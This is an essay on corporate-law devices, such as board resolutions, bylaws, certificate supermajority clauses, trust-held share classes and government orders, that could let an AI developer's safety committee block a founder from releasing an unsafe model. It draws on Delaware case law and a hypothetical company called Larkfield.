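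In June 2019, shareholders of Blue Bell Creameries won an appeal in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The company made only ice cream, and a listeria outbreak from its products killed three people and forced it to recall all of them (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). The directors argued that government inspectors already checked Blue Bell's plants. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that following regulations did not show that the board itself monitored food safety (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). The court also doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

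By the same reasoning, an AI developer's directors could not point to compliance with California's SB 53 as proof that they had overseen safety. The duty is strongest for risks central to the business. AI safety is probably such a risk at Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell little besides access to their models. Meta's directors could argue that their company mainly sells advertising, but that argument gets weaker as Meta spends more on AI.

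The Boeing case applied the duty of oversight to a complicated technology. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed with both kinds of oversight claim. They alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings before the second, according to The D&O Diary (2021). The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports. The directors later agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

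Weil (2021) points out that the court was willing to assume an act of oversight had not happened if it was missing from Boeing's records. An AI safety committee therefore has a practical reason to record which test results it read and what it asked about them.

The duty requires directors to pay attention, but not to reach any particular decision. Directors who study the evidence and release a model in good faith will probably not be liable, even if the model does great harm. They lose this protection if they knowingly break the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so directors who knowingly approved a model that their framework ruled out could face a much stronger claim. Executives could weaken that claim by rewriting the framework before the directors approve the model.

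### The suit against Facebook's directors

Shareholders first sued over Facebook's privacy failures on April 25, 2018, according to PPC Land. They accused the directors of letting the company break its 2012 privacy order. They also claimed the board had agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion in 2019 partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. According to Meta's notice to shareholders, the directors denied all of this, and Zuckerberg denied a separate claim that he had sold shares using inside information.

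The trial began on July 16, 2025, more than seven years after the first complaint. It was the first trial of Caremark claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). After one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to take the stand, the two sides settled for $190 million, about eight hours of Meta's 2025 revenue. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), the shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion, and insurers will pay the $190 million.

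Meta also agreed to a code of conduct for directors that focuses on conflicts of interest and legal compliance, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* adds that the terms included stronger privacy oversight and whistleblower protections. The court approved the settlement in April 2026. The case ended before a judge decided whether the directors had breached their duty, so it gives little guidance to a board that oversees AI.

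Other features of these suits limit their use against unsafe releases. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and must first either ask the board to bring the claim or show that most directors could not judge it fairly. The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter lets a company's certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders usually have to prove bad faith or disloyalty. They can recover only the company's losses, so if a model helped someone attack a hospital, the patients' suffering would count only as far as it cost the company money.

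### Delaware's 2025 law and the moves to Texas and Nevada

In March 2025 Delaware made it easier for companies to defend deals with their controlling shareholders. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, including its effect on earlier deals, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The new protections cover deals with the controlling shareholder and acts that give that person a benefit other shareholders don't get. A model release would rarely count as either, so the law has little effect on legal challenges to the release itself.

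Delaware law now makes directors' independence harder to challenge. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, courts must presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a deal if the director is not a party to it and the board has found the director independent under stock exchange rules. Shareholders need substantial and specific facts to overcome the presumption. It is not enough to show that the founder nominated or voted for the director.

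The 2025 law also limits which records shareholders can demand before they sue. They can generally get minutes and the materials that directors received, but to get most other records they must show a compelling need with clear and convincing evidence. An engineer's email warning that a model was unsafe may therefore stay hidden if nobody passed it to the board.

Texas protects directors further. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025), shareholders who sue a director of a listed company must prove that the director's breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A Texas company can also set a minimum holding, of up to 3% of its stock, for shareholders who want to sue on its behalf, according to Dykema's *Corporate Law Overhaul* (2025). At $580.60 a share, 3% of Meta would be worth about $44 billion. Shareholders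 can combine their holdings, but few groups could reach that amount. Nevada likewise limits directors' liability mainly to intentional misconduct, fraud and knowing violations of law.

In early 2025, Meta was discussing moving its incorporation from Delaware to Texas or another state, according to Reuters' *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025), though the company declined to comment. Two of Meta's directors, Andrew Houston of Dropbox and Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, run businesses that chose to leave Delaware (Mayer Brown, *Reincorporation Considerations*, 2026). Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve a move once the board proposes one. Any safety clause in Meta's certificate of incorporation would therefore need to cover reincorporation, or Zuckerberg and a friendly board could drop the clause by moving to another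 state.

### A dispute over one release

Larkfield, the invented company, has sold about 32 million more Class A shares. Its founder still has 150 million votes, but they are now 56.1% of the 267.4 million total, the same percentage that Zuckerberg's holding companies had in October 2026. The board has seven directors: the founder, three members of a safety committee and three others.

Larkfield's criteria require a model to refuse at least 99% of test requests for help with biological weapons, and its new model refuses 96%. The founder, who is also the chief executive, thinks the test is unrealistic and wants to launch, but the committee won't approve it. Whether the committee can stop the launch depends on which document sets out its authority.

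| Device | Who can undo it | How fast | Main Delaware sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors | The same day, or about three weeks if the founder must first replace directors | 141, 228 |
| Committee charter | A majority of the directors | As for a resolution | 141 |
| Bylaw | The founder alone | About three weeks | 109, 228 |
| Shareholder agreement | The company and the other party together | As soon as both agree | 122(18), 218 |
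| Supermajority clause in the certificate | The board and the required share of all votes | Usually months | 102(b)(4), 242(b)(4) |
| Separate share class or trust | The board, a majority of all votes and the protected class | Only when the class agrees | 141(d), 242(b)(2) |
| Government order | A court or agency | Usually years | None |

### Resolutions, charters and bylaws

If the committee's veto rests on a board resolution, the founder needs the support of all three remaining directors to withdraw it. Committee members can at least force a meeting, because Delaware directors must all consent to act without one. The other directors can remove members from the committee but not from the board, since only shareholders can remove a director, according to Mondaq.

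If even one of the three sides with the committee, the founder has to replace directors. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter lets the founder do this by written consent. Because Larkfield is a listed company, federal securities rules require that the other shareholders receive an information statement at least 20 days before the change takes effect. The old board could use those weeks to explain its decision publicly or to dismiss the founder as chief executive, although the new directors could reverse the dismissal.

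A committee charter is no harder to undo. It can set deadlines, list the evidence the committee must receive and require it to give written reasons, which makes the committee better at its job. But directors who support the founder could add just one sentence to let the full board overrule the committee. If Larkfield had published the charter, outsiders would have a better chance of noticing the change.

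A bylaw offers some protection against the other directors. It could, for example, require six of the seven directors to agree before the board overrules the committee, although directors with the power to amend bylaws might repeal that rule first. It offers almost no protection against the founder, who can repeal it by written consent without replacing anyone. A bylaw also can't make committee members harder to remove. In 2017 the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that required a two-thirds vote to remove directors, because the statute lets a majority remove them.

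A court might still stop the founder. Conrad Black, who controlled most of the votes at the newspaper company Hollinger International, imposed bylaws by written consent, including one that abolished a committee of independent directors. The Court of Chancery rejected the bylaws in 2004. Black had the formal power to impose them, but the court found he had used it unfairly, to escape a contract he had signed with the company.

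Edward Lampert, the controlling shareholder of the retailer Sears Hometown, did better in court in 2024. He had removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop a committee from liquidating part of the business. The court held that a controlling shareholder may not use votes to harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence, but it accepted that Lampert sincerely believed the liquidation would destroy value. Larkfield's founder, who sincerely thinks the safety test is too strict, seems closer to Lampert's position than to Black's. Since 2025, Delaware law has also protected controlling shareholders from paying damages for carelessness.

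### An agreement with shareholders

A contract can outlast the directors who signed it. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against an agreement that gave Ken Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, a veto over many board decisions, because the agreement conflicted with the rule that directors manage the company. The state's legislators responded the same year by allowing such agreements. In *Open for Business*, Bell, Kristy and colleagues list the state Supreme Court's later ruling in the Moelis case among recent steps that protect Delaware's reputation with businesses.

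Founders have mostly used shareholder agreements to gain power over boards, but these agreements could also limit a founder. Under the *Powers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, a company can promise a current or prospective shareholder not to take a specified action without the consent of a named person or body. Larkfield could promise a pension fund that it will not release any model its safety committee has rejected. If the founder replaced the board, the promise would still bind the company.

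They could still appoint a friendlier committee and ask it to approve the model. To prevent that, the contract would have to protect the committee's membership too, or require consent from someone the founder cannot replace. Larkfield might also launch in breach of the contract, and the fund would then quickly need a court order to stop the release. Damages would be a poor remedy, because the fund itself might lose little from a release that endangered everyone else.

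Jenner & Block warns that shareholders can still challenge actions under these agreements as breaches of directors' duties. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The “Section 122 Revolution” and What to Do About It* criticizes the 2024 law for letting a board give away governance rights by contract. A safety agreement would raise the same concern because one board would bind later ones, so it should probably have an expiry date.

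The founder could also sign a contract with other shareholders promising to vote for the committee's members at each election. Zuckerberg's Founder Alignment Agreement shows that a founder will accept detailed personal restrictions, in that case on selling shares and living in California, when the company offers something in return.

### A supermajority clause in the certificate

Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, shareholders can repeal a supermajority requirement in the certificate only by the same supermajority vote. The founder's 56.1% of the votes is therefore not enough to remove a two-thirds rule, even with a loyal board.

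If the founder has a fraction *v* of the votes and the rule requires a fraction *s*, the founder needs (*s* − *v*)/(1 − *v*) of everyone else's votes. At Larkfield, a two-thirds rule requires about 178.3 million of the 267.4 million votes. The founder has 150 million, so the founder would need 28.3 million more, or about 24% of the remaining 117.4 million. An 80% rule requires 213.9 million votes, so the founder would need 63.9 million more, or about 54% of the rest.

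Shareholders who don't vote make the founder's task harder, because these rules normally count all outstanding votes. Meta reported that shares with 92.19% of the voting power were represented at its May 2026 meeting. The last column of the table assumes that Larkfield has the same turnout and that its founder votes all their shares.

| Votes required | Founder has 60.6%: share of other votes needed | Founder has 56.1%: share of other votes needed | Founder has 56.1%: share needed of other votes actually cast |
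|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 15% | 24% | 29% |
| 75% | 37% | 43% | 52% |
| 80% | 49% | 54% | 66% |
| 90% | 75% | 77% | 94% |

A two-thirds rule would stop a founder with no outside support, but a popular founder could probably win the required 29% of the other votes cast. An 80% rule would require a clear majority of the other shareholders who vote. A 90% rule would let a small group of investors block even a sensible correction, so the company might be stuck with safety rules written for much older models.

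The clause also has to prevent the founder from getting around it. If it covers only the removal of committee members, the founder can wait for the annual meeting and elect someone else. Meta's privacy clause has this gap. The certificate could require two-thirds of the votes to elect anyone new to a committee seat. Delaware directors stay in office until shareholders elect a successor, so the current member would remain if nobody reached two-thirds. The certificate should also fix the size of the board, so that the founder cannot add friendly directors. Finally, it should state that no model may be released without the committee's approval, because otherwise the full board could leave the members in place but take away their veto.

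With all of this in the certificate, Larkfield's founder could not lawfully launch the model over the committee's objection. Shareholders could ask a court to block the release because the certificate did not allow it, and Delaware's 2025 law expressly preserves their right to do so. The founder's best lawful option would be to fix the model or persuade the committee that the test was wrong.

### A separate class of shares or a trust

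A company can go further and let a separate class of shares, held by someone other than the founder, elect the safety directors. Anthropic does this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If one of these directors leaves, the remaining directors elected by that class normally choose the replacement.

Delaware lets a company's certificate of incorporation give some directors extra votes on particular matters, so a share class can control safety decisions without controlling the whole board. Larkfield could create a Class S share, held by an independent trust, that elects two of the company's seven directors. Each of the two could have four votes on model releases and one on everything else. They would then outvote the other five by eight to five on a release but have no special power over pay, acquisitions or data centers.

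Under this arrangement the founder could not replace the directors who had rejected the model. An amendment that harmed Class S would need the consent of that class and a majority of all votes. The certificate should also give Class S a separate vote on mergers and on moves to another state, because Delaware courts do not assume that a right to vote on amendments covers them. The vote on moves is especially important for Texas, which since 2025 has let companies eliminate separate class votes.

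A founder who did not want to create new shares could put some existing ones in a voting trust, where trustees would vote them while the founder kept the dividends. Larkfield's founder would fall below half of the votes by putting about 1.64 million Class B shares, or 11% of the founder's holding, in the trust, as long as the transfer did not turn them into one-vote shares. The founder would then need some support from other shareholders or the trustees to replace the board. That support would probably be easy to get in ordinary times, but harder during a public argument about an unsafe model.

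Trustees can also be wrong, so it would help to give them fixed terms, have them publish the reasons for their decisions, and let a large majority of outside shareholders remove them. The founder's votes should not count toward that majority, or the trust would again depend on the person it is meant to restrain.

### A government order

A court order or a binding settlement with a regulator is the hardest legal constraint for a founder to undo. Meta's 2019 privacy order has lasted through changes of policy, directors and presidents, and Zuckerberg cannot use his votes to end it. If a similar order required the committee's approval for releases at Larkfield, launching the model without it could expose the company to penalties and the founder to a contempt case.

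Governments usually need a legal violation, a statute or some other source of leverage over a company before they can impose such terms. An order that proves too weak is also slow to change, as the FTC found when it tried to strengthen its order against Meta. Officials can also stop enforcing an order, and a founder with friends in government may find it easier to get them to do so than to win the support of 54% of the other shareholders.

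### What a committee needs besides a veto

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, divides the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The devices above deal mainly with legal structure and binding decisions. Even with a fully protected veto, a committee could approve a dangerous model because it saw only a reassuring summary.

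Under Delaware law, any director can inspect company records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and if the company objects, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. Larkfield's committee could therefore demand the full test results, including the 4% of requests that the model did not refuse. But a lawsuit over records would take too long during a launch, so the charter should give the committee direct access to the test systems and the staff who run them.

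The committee also needs a few technical employees of its own, whose pay and promotion do not depend on the executives who want to launch. They could rerun important tests and explain how far to trust the scores. The committee should have a budget that management cannot cut during the year.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued for internal auditors who would report to the board, check whether the company's risk management works and give whistleblowers a contact. He also warned that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and that auditors are useful only if they can recognize bad practices. A board committee could reduce the risk of capture by taking charge of hiring and dismissing the head of internal audit. Outside evaluators would help identify bad practices, especially if they briefed the committee without executives present.

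Employees need a way to reach the committee before a launch, and SB 53's quarterly reports do not guarantee one. The committee should receive urgent reports directly, and management should need its consent to dismiss anyone who has recently made one. This requirement would let the committee examine the evidence before a dismissal, but it would not protect staff who leak secrets or break other rules. OpenAI's committee does not appear to have had such a right when the company fired three safety researchers in October 2026.

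Members also need protection because shareholders might sue them for delaying a profitable model. The members would probably win, but the case could be expensive. Larkfield can promise in its certificate or bylaws to pay their legal costs. After the members vote, the company cannot cancel the promise in retaliation unless the promise itself allows it.

### Expertise, delay and deadlock

Most directors know much less about AI than the people whose models they would be judging. EY's 2025 review of filings by Fortune 100 companies found that 40% had given a board committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier, but a committee can be given that job without having the skills to do it. A company can recruit at least one or two specialists, as OpenAI did with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. The other members can still ask whether the model met the criteria. Larkfield's directors, for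 example, can see that 96% is below 99% without being biologists. Members can also ask who disagreed and what would happen if the tests were wrong.

Committee members do need expertise to judge whether 99% was the right standard, and the founder may be right about that. The committee should be able to change a bad standard, but it should do so in writing and with advice from people who do not work on the model. Ideally the change would apply only to later models, so that nobody could lower the standard to let a failing model launch.

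A more serious drawback is that a slow committee could delay a model that is safe or that helps defend against attacks. The charter could give the committee 14 days to decide once it has complete evidence, with one extension if it explains what is missing. A release should still require the committee's approval after the deadline, since managers could otherwise get a model released without it by flooding members with documents. Members could save time by following the tests during training instead of first seeing them just before launch.

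A veto could also paralyze the company if the committee and the founder refused to compromise. Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian to run a company whose directors are hopelessly divided, but only if the division threatens irreparable injury and the shareholders cannot end it. Larkfield is unlikely to reach that point over one model, because it could keep selling its existing products and the committee would control only releases. To end a long dispute, the certificate could let the full board overrule the committee if six of the seven directors agreed and the board published its reasons. The founder would then have to persuade at least two of the three committee members.

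### Getting the founder to agree

The strongest company rules cannot be adopted without the founder's votes, and a founder who can already get a release approved has little reason to give up that power. Zuckerberg might also argue that a future committee could be less competent or less public-spirited than he is. That concern is reasonable, and setting the committee's powers to expire after five or seven years would partly address it, because shareholders could let them lapse if the committee had performed badly.

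Founders make concessions when they need something from others. Before a company goes public, investors can refuse to buy shares without a safety clause. Meta may need hundreds of billions of dollars, so large buyers of its new Class C shares could ask for an agreement on releases. Delaware law now allows a company to make such an agreement with prospective shareholders. The pension funds and other investors suing over those shares could also seek a safety clause in a settlement. Lawyers for Facebook's shareholders got governance changes by settling a privacy case, although the current suit is not about AI safety.

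Delaware lets a board reserve the right to abandon a change to the certificate after shareholders approve it but before it takes effect. If Meta's directors reserved that right in October, they have until January 19, 2027 to tell Zuckerberg that they will abandon the new certificate unless it protects their authority over releases. Their agreement with him may rule this out, and he could try to replace them, though that might alarm the investors whose money Meta needs.
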